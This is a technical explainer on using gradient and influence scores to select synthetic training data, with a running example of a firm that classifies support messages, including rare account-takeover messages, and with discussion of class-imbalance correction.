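Suppose a classifier has only two parameters and the real gradient is (1, 0.5). A synthetic message with gradient (0.8, 0.2) scores 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so training on it should help. One with gradient (−0.6, 1.0) scores −0.1 and should do slight harm. One with gradient (4, −1) scores 3.5, so it seems to be the best of the three.

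*Adaptive Data Selection for Text Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked the approximation on small text classifiers. Over 720 batches, it compared the predicted fall in loss on a set of real examples with the measured fall. The correlation was 0.9999 at a step size of 0.001 and 0.989 at 0.01.

### What the score takes into account

For the last layer of a classifier, the score is easy to interpret. The gradient for one message combines its features (the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text) with its error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The score of a synthetic message s against a real message r is then

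(error of s · error of r) × (features of s · features of r)

Suppose there are only two classes, takeover and billing, and the classifier gives a real takeover message a 20% chance of being a takeover. Its error is −0.8 for takeover and +0.8 for billing. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| Synthetic message | Probability of its label | Product of errors | Product of features | Score |
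|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text, labelled takeover | 40% | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Similar text, wrongly labelled billing | 60% | −0.64 | 0.9 | −0.58 |
| Obvious takeover, already learned | 99% | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated text, labelled takeover | 40% | 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

This single score therefore reflects whether the label is right, whether the text is relevant and whether the classifier can still learn from it. Filtering and weighting methods usually need a separate check for each. The score also changes during training, as the classifier learns some kinds of message and not others.

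### Why the highest score can mislead

The message with gradient (4, −1) scores highest mainly because its gradient is long. The cosine, which ignores length, is 0.98 for the message with gradient (0.8, 0.2) and only 0.76 for this one. A long gradient also means a large step, for which the approximation is less accurate. If the real loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the exact fall in loss is

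η·(g_r · g_s) − (η²/2)·‖g_s‖²

| Gradient | Score | Cosine | Fall in real loss, step size 0.1 | Fall in real loss, step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.087 | 0.365 |
| (−0.6, 1.0) | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.017 | −0.220 |
| (4, −1) | 3.5 | 0.76 | 0.265 | −0.375 |

With the larger step, the message with the highest score does the most harm. Jing, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility*, prove that the scores rank two examples correctly if the step size is small enough. It is small enough if it is at most twice the gap between the two scores, divided by the product of the curvature and the sum of the examples' squared gradient lengths. For the messages scoring 0.9 and 3.5, that limit is 0.29.

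Wrong labels also cause long gradients, because the classifier gives them a low probability and so makes a large error. Zhang and colleagues selected training questions for a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. One asked whose acceptance speech of more than three minutes had led to a time limit at the Academy Awards. The answer is a person, but the researchers had deliberately changed the label to "number". This mislabelled question scored 0.249, while a correctly labelled one about the number of American soldiers in South Korea scored 0.009. The words "more than 3 minutes" probably made the mislabelled question look useful for learning about numbers.

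EL2N, a rule that keeps the examples with the largest errors, gave an average macro F1 of 59.5 over eight tasks, compared with 71.1 for random selection. In four of those tasks, up to half the labels in some sources were wrong.

Using the cosine as the score removes the advantage of long gradients, but it also discards information about how much an example would change the classifier. A message that the classifier has already learned, with a gradient of (0.02, 0.01), has a cosine of 1, even though training on it would change almost nothing.

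### ProGen, SunGen and LESS

Early methods for synthetic text had no real examples on which to compute the gradient, so they used synthetic ones. In *ProGen*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022) extended their ZeroGen method by repeatedly showing the generator its most useful texts. Each round, GPT2-XL wrote 1,000 texts and the researchers trained a classifier on everything written so far. They then scored a sample of 10,000 texts and used the best 50 as examples for the next round's prompts. Always using these examples made the texts less varied, so the researchers used them only half the time.

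The scores came from the influence function, which also includes the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The influence function estimates the effect of giving a text slightly more weight and fully retraining the classifier, rather than taking one training step. For large models, inverting the Hessian takes a lot of computation and can give unstable results, so later methods usually leave it out.

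The table shows the accuracy of DistilBERT on film, electronics and restaurant reviews.

| Examples in the prompt | Film (SST-2) | Electronics | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ZeroGen) | 82.8% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Random synthetic texts | 86.8% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| Most influential synthetic texts | 87.2% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Real texts | 90.2% | 91.0% | 91.4% |

Choosing the examples by influence scored 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than choosing them at random. On film reviews, nearly all of the gain came from having examples in the prompt at all. Real examples worked best, but they came from the test sets.

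*Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2022) introduces SunGen, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each synthetic text using two nested optimisations. The inner one trains the classifier with the current weights, and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower the trained classifier's loss on a separate validation set. If the inner training is a single gradient step with learning rate η, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to a text's weight is −η times the inner product of the text's gradient and the validation gradient. SunGen therefore raises the weights of texts for which this inner product is positive, but it repeats the calculation as the classifier and weights change.

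SunGen's validation set is synthetic too, so some of its labels are wrong. To limit the damage, both SunGen and ProGen measure validation loss with reverse cross-entropy, which is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the given label. Suppose that 20% of the labels in a two-class task are flipped at random. If the classifier gives the true label a probability p, the expected loss is proportional to

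0.8·(1 − p) + 0.2·p = 0.2 + 0.6·(1 − p)

The best classifier is the same as with clean labels if the labelling errors are close to random, but not if there is a consistent mistake, such as labelling every late refund as a dispute.

Across eight classification tasks, SunGen raised average accuracy from 74.4% to 81.6% for a small LSTM and from 83.2% to 86.0% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT reached 92.3% when trained on human-labelled data. On IMDb, an LSTM trained on 20,000 texts that SunGen selected reached 80.0%, compared with 78.3% for one trained on the full million.

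Real validation data did not clearly improve the weights. On four tasks, the synthetic validation set gave accuracies between 0.5 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the real one. Gao and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy with the real data, so the comparison changed the loss function as well as the data. All four tasks also involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, where the generator and human readers mostly agree on the labels.

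LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses real examples of the target task to select instruction data for language models. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, give its score for a training example z and a target example z′ as

Σ η̄ᵢ · cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

The sum is over versions of the model saved after each pass through the data, because an example can be useful early in training and redundant later. The average step size in pass i is η̄ᵢ, and Γ is the step the Adam optimiser would take on z. Adam rescales each parameter's update using past gradients, so that step can point in a different direction from the gradient.

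### How FROST filters during training

Wu and colleagues introduced FROST in September 2026. It filters synthetic data while the model trains on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, always keeping all the real data. For the first 5% of training, the model learns from real data alone. At each later step, FROST does the following:

1. It updates a running average of the real gradient, in which the previous average counts for 99% and the current batch for 1%. This smooths out differences between batches.
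2. It scores each synthetic example by the inner product of its gradient with this average. It uses the gradient of one layer only, usually the last, which keeps the cost low.
3. It averages the scores in the synthetic batch and compares the result with recent batches. If the average lies between 0.025 standard deviations below the recent mean and 1 standard deviation above it, the whole batch stays.
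4. Otherwise, it filters the batch using the quartiles of its scores, Q₁ and Q₃. It drops examples below Q₁ and those above Q₃ + 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁).

For example, if a batch has quartiles of 0.2 and 1.0, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 2.2. Of the three messages in the earlier example, these cutoffs keep the one scoring 0.9 and remove those scoring −0.1 and 3.5.

Wu and colleagues tested whether very high scores are a problem. They trained an image classifier for 20 passes over the data, then continued training from the same point with synthetic batches whose average scores were low, moderate or high. With high-scoring batches, accuracy peaked higher early on, but after 30 steps it was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for moderate-scoring batches.

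FROST's lower cutoff is relative, so it removes roughly the lowest quarter of every filtered batch, even if every example in the batch would help. FROST can therefore discard useful examples from a good pool and keep harmful ones from a bad pool.

### How FROST compares with other filters

The image tests used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 real training images each. Wu and colleagues added 1,800 or 2,000 synthetic images per class from one of three generators. FROST dropped about a quarter of them, and the other filters were set to drop the same share. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 real test images.

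| Synthetic images added | FLUX | SANA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.04% | 76.04% | 76.04% |
| All | 80.31% | 79.32% | 79.46% |
| Random selection | 80.33% | 79.61% | 79.34% |
| Clusters near real images (DS3) | 80.01% | 79.77% | 79.44% |
| Covariance matching | 79.92% | 79.21% | 79.21% |
| InfoBatch | 79.84% | 78.94% | 79.24% |
| OrderDP | 80.36% | 79.71% | 79.66% |
| FROST | 80.89% | 79.97% | 80.60% |

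FROST beat the full pool by 0.58 to 1.14 points and random selection by 0.36 to 1.26 points. Covariance matching did worse than random selection for all three generators, although it had done well when Rezaei and colleagues kept only 8% of their pool. DS3 did worse than random selection for one generator and slightly better for the other two. InfoBatch, which drops some low-loss examples, was always worse than random selection, while OrderDP, which favours high-loss examples, was always slightly better.

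The paper gives no error bars for these results. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test images, and training adds more variation. FROST's lead over random selection with SANA images could be due to chance, although FROST came first for all three generators. Even the largest gain from filtering was much smaller than the 3.3 to 4.3 points gained by adding the unfiltered images.

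For a language task, the researchers fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters to turn questions into SQL database queries. They had 8,659 real examples and 34,636 synthetic ones. Accuracy was 57.1% with real data alone, 64.8% with all the synthetic data, and 65.7% with FROST, which dropped about a fifth of it. Random selection gave 64.1%, and GREATS, another gradient method, gave 65.3%. The test set has about 1,000 questions, so FROST's gain over using all the synthetic data is about nine questions. FROST was more accurate on the hardest questions (42.8% against 39.2%) but less accurate on the next hardest group (54.6% against 56.9%).

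The clearest benefit came from a model that ranks adverts by predicting purchases and other conversions. The researchers made the synthetic examples by pairing real conversions that had no known link to an advert with adverts that had probably led to them. No language model wrote these examples, and many of the pairings were presumably wrong. The measure is normalised entropy, the model's loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average conversion rate.

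| Synthetic data | Share dropped | Change in normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.211% worse |
| Random selection | 30% | 0.118% worse |
| Random selection | 70% | 0.023% worse |
| FROST, batch test only | 70% | 0.074% worse |
| FROST, quartile filter only | 54% | 0.036% worse |
| FROST | 36% | 0.096% better |

The changes are relative to training on real data alone. In earlier work on such systems, researchers treated an improvement of 0.02% as significant. FROST was the only method in the table that made the synthetic data worth using. It used stricter cutoffs than in the other tests because the labels were noisier. A gradient filter probably helps more when many labels are wrong, as here, than when most of the pool is already useful.

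### Using gradient scores with 300 real examples

FROST had at least 8,659 real examples in every test, and billions in the advert system. With 300 real messages, the firm would get a much less reliable estimate of the real gradient. Suppose the gradients of individual messages vary around (1, 0.5) with a standard deviation of 4 in each direction. Averaged over 300 messages, the score of 0.9 in the earlier example has a standard error of 0.19. Averaged over only the six takeover messages, it has a standard error of 1.35, and the helpful message it belongs to has a 25% chance of scoring below zero.

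Writing more candidates doesn't reduce this error, because the firm compares every candidate with the same six messages, so all the scores favour texts that resemble those six. FROST's running average doesn't reduce it either, because it only smooths out differences between batches. Even calculating the gradient over all 300 messages at once would leave the same sampling error.

The real gradient can also vanish. FROST calculates it from the data the model trains on, and a network can memorise 300 messages within a few passes. Its loss and gradient on those messages then fall almost to zero, even if it still mislabels new ones. The firm should therefore calculate the scores early in training, or from messages it keeps out of training. With 300 messages, it can hold out a different fifth each time, train on the rest and score candidates against the held-out fifth.

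Jing and colleagues also found that scores from early in training work better. They used a small model to choose maths problems with pictures for training larger models, and it chose best after only 5% of its initial training. When fully trained, it tended to learn the errors in the synthetic data. They selected from 351,157 candidates using only 100 real examples as a reference. A model trained on the best-scoring half did 1.8 points better than one trained on examples that a large language model had approved. This suggests that a small reference set can be enough, although the task was not classification and they had matched the 100 examples closely to their test set.

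Zhang and colleagues provide closer evidence for text classification. Their candidates were human-written texts, some with deliberately wrong labels and others from a different product domain. They kept 20% of each pool, using 256 or 512 real examples to guide selection and another 256 to choose settings. The table shows macro F1 on real test data.

| Training data | Question types | News topics | Average of eight tasks |
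|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 68.8 | 86.4 | 71.1 |
| Highest gradient scores | 70.0 | 84.1 | 73.2 |
| Highest gradient cosines | 69.3 | 86.4 | 73.3 |
| Gradient score plus label check | 77.8 | 86.2 | 74.7 |
| Full method (DVC) | 81.1 | 86.1 | 75.4 |
| Full pool | 83.0 | 87.3 | 77.8 |
| Reference examples only | 67.2 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

The gradient score beat random selection by 2.1 points on average but did worse on news topics. A simple label check added another 1.5 points. It tests whether the real examples most similar to a candidate have the same label, adjusting for how common that label is. The mislabelled question about the acceptance speech scored 0.148, and the one about soldiers scored 0.963. DVC adds measures of variety and uncertainty, and limits how much the gradient score may fall to improve them.

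On average, no selection rule beat training on the full pool, even though much of it was noisy. A firm with 4,000 candidates can easily train on all of them, so it has little reason to throw away 80%. It could use the scores to remove the worst examples instead. Zhang and colleagues warn that with too few reference examples, DVC can do worse than random selection. Their candidates lacked the stylistic differences between generated and real text, so the results mainly show how well the scores handle wrong labels and changes of subject.

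### Why examples can be worth more or less together

Scoring each message separately overvalues repetition. If a message about a changed password has a high score, so do 20 slightly different versions of it. GREATS therefore lowers a candidate's score when its gradient resembles those of messages already selected:

new score = g_r · g_s − η·(g_s · sum of selected gradients)

Suppose η is 0.5 and the firm has selected the message with gradient (0.8, 0.2), which scored 0.9. A copy of that message now scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.56. A different message, with gradient (0, 1.5), scored 0.75 before the selection and now scores 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60, so it is the better second choice.

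Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, studied the difference between individual and joint effects in language-model training. They compared the average effect of one step on each example in a group with the effect of one step on the whole group, which follows the average gradient. To a first approximation the two are equal. They prove that the difference is at most

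(β·η²/2)·σ²

where β is the largest curvature of the real loss and σ² is the gradient diversity, the average squared distance of the examples' gradients from the group's average gradient.

For example, take two messages with gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), a real gradient of (1, 0.5), a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1. A step on the first lowers the real loss by 0.20, and a step on the second raises it by 0.10, so the average fall is 0.05. A joint step lowers the loss by 0.095 because the 3 and the −3 cancel. The difference of 0.045 equals the bound, because σ² is 9. Two identical messages with gradient (1, 0) would also lower the loss by 0.095, whether used separately or together. Scoring messages individually would therefore make the varied pair look about half as useful as the identical pair, although the two pairs are equally useful.

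To test whether this matters in practice, Jiao and Xiong built 500 to 1,000 groups of synthetic texts for each experiment, with each group drawing on between one and 20 topics. The groups had nearly the same average individual effect, but their joint effects varied much more widely. Jiao and Xiong then trained models on groups chosen at random, by average individual effect, or by joint effect. They used a set of 128 examples as the reference. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks for pre-training and six for reasoning.

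| Training and group size | Random | Individual effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 5,120 texts | 30.9% | 31.2% | 32.0% |
| Pre-training, 10,240 texts | 30.8% | 30.5% | 31.0% |
| Reasoning, 128 problems | 34.2% | 33.5% | 35.2% |
| Reasoning, 512 problems | 34.0% | 34.2% | 35.2% |

Choosing by joint effect was best each time, but the margins were small. In the first row, almost all of its lead over choosing by individual effects came from one question-answering benchmark, SQuAD, where the score rose from 10% to 16%. The two methods had identical SQuAD scores when the groups were twice as large.

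The pre-training gains were mostly on tasks where the model writes its answer. With groups of 5,120 texts, choosing by joint effect improved scores on these tasks by 16.9% relative to the starting model, compared with 6.3% for choosing by individual effects and 4.7% for random choice. On multiple-choice tasks, all three methods improved scores by 3.8% to 4.8%.

Text classification is more like a multiple-choice task because the model chooses from a fixed set of labels, so the firm shouldn't expect the larger gains. But the results don't show that joint effects are unimportant for classification. The model had only 400 million parameters and scored close to chance on three of the five multiple-choice benchmarks, so those scores could hardly reflect a better choice of training data.

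Measuring joint effects takes a lot of compute for a language model, so Jiao and Xiong used gradient diversity to decide which groups to measure. They measured the most diverse fifth and estimated the rest, which found 75% of the groups in the true top tenth, compared with 20% when they picked the fifth at random. A firm with a small classifier may not need this shortcut. It could divide its pool into 20 groups of 200 messages and train the classifier on the real messages plus each group in turn. It would need to repeat each run with several random seeds, because the differences between groups could be smaller than the differences between seeds.

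### Using influence to improve the generator

Choosing groups well can't supply a kind of message that is missing from the pool. OptimSyn (Fan and colleagues, April 2026) uses influence to change what the generator writes. One language model reads a source document and writes instructions for a good question about it. A second model follows these instructions to write a question and answer. The pair's LESS score, measured against real validation questions, is the reward used to train the first model through reinforcement learning. Badly formed pairs receive a small penalty instead.

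To check the reward, Fan and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic pairs. A subset's average reward explained a little over half of the variation in test accuracy (R² of 0.57 and 0.54). Closeness to the validation questions in embedding space did not reliably predict test accuracy.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on OptimSyn's history and social science data answered 57.0% of a set of history questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for the best of nine other public datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the influence reward, because the datasets also differed in their sources, size and generators. In medicine, the researchers used the test questions of the MedQA benchmark to calculate the reward and then reported accuracy on MedQA. The reported increase from 51.5% before training to 58.8% is therefore probably too favourable.

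A firm could use the same idea to improve its prompts for takeover messages without reinforcement learning. It would write several prompts and compare the average scores of the messages each one produces. But with only six real takeover messages as the reference, the prompt with the highest average may be the one that best reproduces those six incidents.

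## Rare classes in long-tailed data

The firm needs its six takeover messages as examples in the generator's prompt, as a reference for selecting candidates, and as a test of the finished classifier. If it uses the same message for more than one of these purposes, the results look better than they are. The firm can divide its 180 billing messages among the three purposes, but six messages are too few to divide well, so synthetic data are hardest to check in the class where the firm most wants them.

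### Why the gap is widest for rare classes

A class that is rare in the firm's data may also be rare in the generator's training data. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Objects*, trained image classifiers on five real photographs per class, then added synthetic images made with a simple method. Accuracy on pet breeds rose from 83.2% to 87.3%, but accuracy on aircraft models fell from 39.6% to 35.5%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the generator, Stable Diffusion, knows little about aircraft models.

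A class can be rare in a dataset but common in the text a generator was trained on. People have written a great deal online about hacked accounts, for example, but much of it is news and advice, so a generator may accurately describe how takeovers happen without reproducing the way victims describe them to a support desk.

When the generator has little information about a class, it tends to produce textbook cases that resemble one another. In Inoshita's emotion datasets, the texts that Llama generated from a class name alone formed one or two dense clusters outside the range of the real texts. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) also reports too little variety in generated table rows, and warns that a classifier trained on the imbalanced data often performs too poorly to check the labels of those rows. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce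 Domains* (2026) found that image classifiers recognised generated examples more easily than real ones, and concludes that generators tend to produce simplified cases.

Synthetic examples of a rare class can also resemble a common class. Suppose many of the synthetic takeover messages complain only about an unfamiliar charge, as do 5% of real billing messages. Those billing messages make up 3% of all messages, while takeovers make up 2%. If a classifier labeled every message about an unfamiliar charge a takeover, at least 60% of those labels would be wrong, even if it found every real takeover.

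### Higher recall with more false alarms

A hypothetical firm receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are about takeovers. Adding synthetic takeover messages to the training data makes the firm's classifier more likely to predict a takeover, so recall usually rises, but precision may fall.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers found | 60 | 160 |
| Other messages wrongly flagged | 20 | 294 |
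| Recall | 30% | 80% |
| Precision | 75% | 35% |
| F1 for takeovers | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.4% | 96.7% |

The F1 score improves even though about two in three flagged messages are now false alarms. Overall accuracy falls by less than two points and shows neither the better recall nor the worse precision. The firm should therefore check recall and precision for each class.

Published results often omit precision. Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, adapted an image generator to a rare class using 20 to 50 real images. Adding the generated images raised recall and F1 for the rare class on chest X-rays and on photographs of cracked tiles, with smaller gains as the synthetic share grew. As the table shows, recall and F1 can both rise even when precision falls by a large amount.

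Overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much synthetic data to use. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), the setting with the highest overall accuracy did not have the highest average accuracy per class. The best per-class average was 89.2%, compared with 87.2% without synthetic images, but the differences between settings were small relative to the variation between training runs.

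### When the generator's style gives away the label

Suppose the firm adds 174 synthetic takeover messages to its six real ones, so that takeovers are as numerous as billing messages, and adds nothing to the other classes. Every synthetic message is then about a takeover, so a classifier could find the 97% of training takeovers that are synthetic, with no false alarms, just by recognising the generator's style. In use, this rule would find no takeovers, because real customers don't write in that style. The classifier may also learn that a human style is evidence against a takeover, since 294 of the 300 real messages are about something else.

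*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) shows that a classifier can use the difference between real and synthetic images to predict an image's class. The classifier was trained on the classes of CIFAR-100 in stages, with real images for the newest classes and synthetic images for the older ones. When tested on real images of the older classes, it assigned them to the newest classes, which were the only ones with real training images.

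In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) describe how balancing a dataset with synthetic images can introduce a new bias. If most men in a set of photographs are smiling and most women are not, developers might add synthetic pictures of smiling women. A model can then learn that women smile in synthetic pictures but not in real ones. The paper proves that when groups are unevenly spread across classes, no choice of synthetic additions can make class (smiling or not) independent of the combination of group (men or women) and source (real or synthetic).

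The firm faces a similar limit. Whether a message is real or synthetic is unrelated to its class only if the synthetic messages have the same class shares as the real ones. But then takeovers still make up only 2% of the combined data, so adding the synthetic messages doesn't correct the imbalance.

Generating messages for every class makes the classifier less likely to rely on the generator's style, though it still can. If the firm adds all 4,000 candidates, 1,000 per class, style no longer separates takeovers from billing, and the classifier has to use the content. To test for reliance on style, the firm can have the generator write 100 new billing messages. If a classifier whose only synthetic training messages were takeovers labels many of them as takeovers, it has probably learned the style.

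Another remedy is to train on synthetic and real data in separate stages. Qraitem and colleagues train first on balanced synthetic images, then on real ones. Across three image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% over earlier methods. But the second stage uses the imbalanced real data, which can undo some of the benefit, so they also combined it with methods such as resampling. They studied groups of uneven size within classes, not rare classes. For the firm, the second stage would include only six takeovers.

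### Correcting for the class proportions

Even a classifier that ignores style will predict takeovers too often if it learned from the balanced pool. Takeovers made up 25% of its training data but make up only 2% of real messages. The firm can correct the predicted probabilities afterwards, without retraining. If Q(y | x) is the classifier's probability for class y, the corrected probability is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)·[P(y)/Q(y)] / Σ Q(k | x)·[P(k)/Q(k)]

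where the sum runs over all classes k. The numerator multiplies each probability by the class's real share divided by its share of the training data, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.60 to takeover and 0.40 to billing for the message "There's a charge on my account that I didn't make."

| Class | Classifier's probability | Real share / training share | Product | Corrected probability |
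|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | 0.60 | 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 | 0.048 | 4.8% |
| Billing | 0.40 | 0.60/0.25 = 2.40 | 0.960 | 95.2% |

The prediction changes from takeover to billing. The wording makes takeover 1.5 times as likely as billing when the classes are equally common, but billing is 30 times as common among real messages, so billing is 20 times as likely as takeover.

The correction changes only the balance between classes. It assumes that the synthetic messages within each class are like the real ones, and that the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the data it learned from. If the generator put too many unfamiliar charges into its takeover messages, the 0.60 is already too high.

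The real share is also uncertain when it is estimated from six messages out of 300. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which gives a corrected probability between 1.7% and 9.7%. Labelling more randomly chosen messages would narrow this range.

The training shares must be those of the data the classifier learned from. If the firm has already weighted the pool to match the real class shares, correcting the probabilities as well would correct for the difference twice. Repeated or oversampled messages also count towards the training shares. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind. The researchers calculated sampling frequencies from real images, then sampled from a synthetic pool that contained too many images with rivers. This shifted how readily the model predicted rivers,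 and it performed worse on them than with real images alone.

When the training data mixes real and synthetic messages, a classifier that can tell them apart may learn that takeovers make up 25% of the synthetic messages but 2% of the real ones. It would then already use the 2% share for messages from customers, and the correction would lower the predicted probability of a takeover a second time. To check this, the firm can compare the average predicted probability of a takeover on randomly sampled real messages with the real share. If the average is already about 2%, no correction is needed.

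### When errors have different costs

Choosing the class with the highest corrected probability minimises the number of errors, which makes sense when all errors cost about the same. But a missed takeover may cost the firm far more than a billing message sent to the security team. The firm should flag a message when

probability of takeover × cost of a miss > probability of billing × cost of a false alarm

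The firm should flag the message about the unfamiliar charge if a missed takeover costs more than 20 times as much as a false alarm. For example, if a missed takeover costs $200 and a false alarm costs $2 of staff time, the firm should flag the message even though the probability of a takeover is only 4.8%.

If the firm leaves the probabilities uncorrected and picks the most probable class, it also implicitly treats a missed takeover as 30 times as costly as a misfiled billing message, because billing messages are 30 times as common. It will flag too many messages as takeovers if the true cost ratio is five, and too few if it is 100. At a ratio of 100, the firm should flag any message with a corrected takeover probability above about 1%, which corresponds to 23% before correction.

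It is therefore usually best to correct the probabilities first and then set the threshold from the costs. If the firm instead wants the highest average recall, with every class counting equally, the uncorrected probabilities are the right ones to use because they treat all classes as equally common.

### Repeating real texts or writing new ones

In the patent study, repeating real texts gave one classifier most of the benefit of adding generated ones. Inoshita compared the two approaches on imbalanced sets of posts labelled with 13 or 28 emotions. In the set with 28 emotions, the most common class was over 500 times as large as the rarest, which had as few as three examples. Each method added about 5,000 texts to 5,000 real ones. The table shows macro F1 for DistilBERT, averaged over five runs.

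| Added texts | 13 emotions | 28 emotions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| Repeated real texts (EmbSMOTE) | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| Real texts with random punctuation (AEDA) | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Llama paraphrases (AugGPT) | 0.540 | 0.257 |
| Llama texts from the class name alone | 0.522 | 0.232 |
| Llama texts based on clusters of real ones (CIEGAD) | 0.521 | 0.229 |

EmbSMOTE picks a point between the embeddings of two real texts in the same class, then adds the real text closest to that point. It adds no new wording, yet it did better than every Llama method. Part of the gain probably comes from longer training, since doubling the number of texts while keeping three passes roughly doubles the number of updates.

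In the largest classes, with at least 250 real examples, the choice of method hardly mattered. Most of the advantage of repeating real texts came from classes with 20 to 250 examples. Six of the classes with fewer than 20 examples had an F1 of zero in every run with repeated texts, edited texts or texts written from the class name. Only CIEGAD and VoidGen, a method that targets gaps in the real data, sometimes scored above zero on these classes, with F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.33.

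On this evidence, the firm should first try repeating its 24 refund disputes, but it has more reason to generate takeover messages. However, the best generation methods were unreliable in the rarest classes, and both generators in the study had only 8 billion parameters. With Qwen3, the newer generator, CIEGAD was statistically tied with EmbSMOTE on the 28 emotions.

When Inoshita reduced the 13-emotion training set to 1,000 real texts, generation with CIEGAD scored slightly higher than EmbSMOTE (0.200 versus 0.184), but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. At 2,000 texts, EmbSMOTE was ahead again.

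New messages from real people bring in new words, but repeating existing texts doesn't. *Extrapolated Markov Chain Oversampling Method for Imbalanced Text Classification* (Avela and Ilmonen, 2025) addresses this without a language model. The method builds each new text word by word, based on how often one word follows another in the rare class and, to a lesser extent, in the common class. If takeover messages are rare and billing messages are common, a new takeover message could use words found only in billing messages. However, borrowing too much from billing messages could blur the difference between the classes.

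### AutoGeTS and the choice of prompt examples

If a rare class has more than a handful of real messages, the firm also has to choose which ones to put in the prompt. *AUTOGETS* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice for a company's ticketing system, which sorts 39,100 messages into 15 classes. The method repeatedly picks a set of real messages from one class, has GPT-3.5 write more like them, retrains the classifier with the new messages and tests it. It then keeps the best classifier.

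Xue and colleagues tried three ways of picking the examples. The first moves a window across a map of the messages and samples from each region, the second searches promising regions more closely, and the third uses a genetic algorithm to evolve better sets. None was best for every class. The table shows recall, the percentage of each class found, before and after an hour of searching with the best method for that class. These figures were converted from the relative gains Xue and colleagues report.

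| Class | Messages | Original recall | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 11,350 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| T1 | 8,529 | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| T10 | 1,699 | 54.0% | 60.6% |
| T15 | 543 | 45.2% | 56.3% |
| T11 | 471 | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| T12 | 358 | 48.4% | 64.0% |
| T13 | 180 | 33.3% | 44.4% |

Rare classes gained most, except for T11, which the classifier already recognised well. Class size is therefore only a rough guide to where synthetic data will help.

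The gains for the rarest classes come from few messages. All the reported changes for T13 are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the classifier originally found 15 test messages and the best search found five more. Each result also comes from the best of the many classifiers tried in a search, so the same gain shouldn't be expected from a single batch of synthetic messages. Xue and colleagues don't report precision for individual classes, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

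The common classes lost very little recall. When the first search method added messages to any of the other classes, recall on T1 fell by at most 0.5% of its original value. Other rare classes were less stable. Recall on T15 fell by 1.9% to 9.4% in all 14 searches aimed at other classes. Since this happened whichever class received the new messages, the original classifier may have done unusually well on T15. Even so, a firm that adds takeover messages should check whether recall on its refund disputes has fallen.

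The results don't separate the benefit of generating examples from the benefit of choosing good ones, because there is no comparison with randomly chosen examples from the same class. A second test, on 10,000 gift-card reviews, raises doubts about how much the language model contributed. The best search with GPT-3.5 raised recall from zero to 15.8% on the 121 two-star reviews, from 4.9% to 18.8% on three-star reviews, and from 17.4% to 34.8% on four-star reviews. But the best searches with AEDA, which only inserts punctuation, reached exactly the same recall in all three classes. A method that swaps, inserts and deletes words did worse.

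### Borrowing variety from the common classes

The largest improvements for rare classes come from image generation. Yang and colleagues' method, BOB, is based on the idea that features that don't define a rare class can be taken from other classes. A bird species with three photographs may appear against only one background, but the full dataset contains many.

BOB first has a model describe the background and pose in each real photograph, then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the photographs with captions that name the class, background and pose. To generate new images, it combines each class name with a background and pose drawn at random from the whole dataset. This keeps a classifier from learning to associate a species with a particular background.

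Yang and colleagues tested BOB on CUB-LT, a set of bird photographs in which the most common species has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. They brought each species up to about 200 images, counting repeated real ones. Like BOB, the earlier method DataDream fine-tunes the generator, but it uses only the class name as a caption.

| Real photographs per species | Real data only | With DataDream | With BOB |
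|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | 86.0% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 5 to 20 | 65.2% | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| Fewer than 5 | 17.8% | 39.7% | 53.5% |

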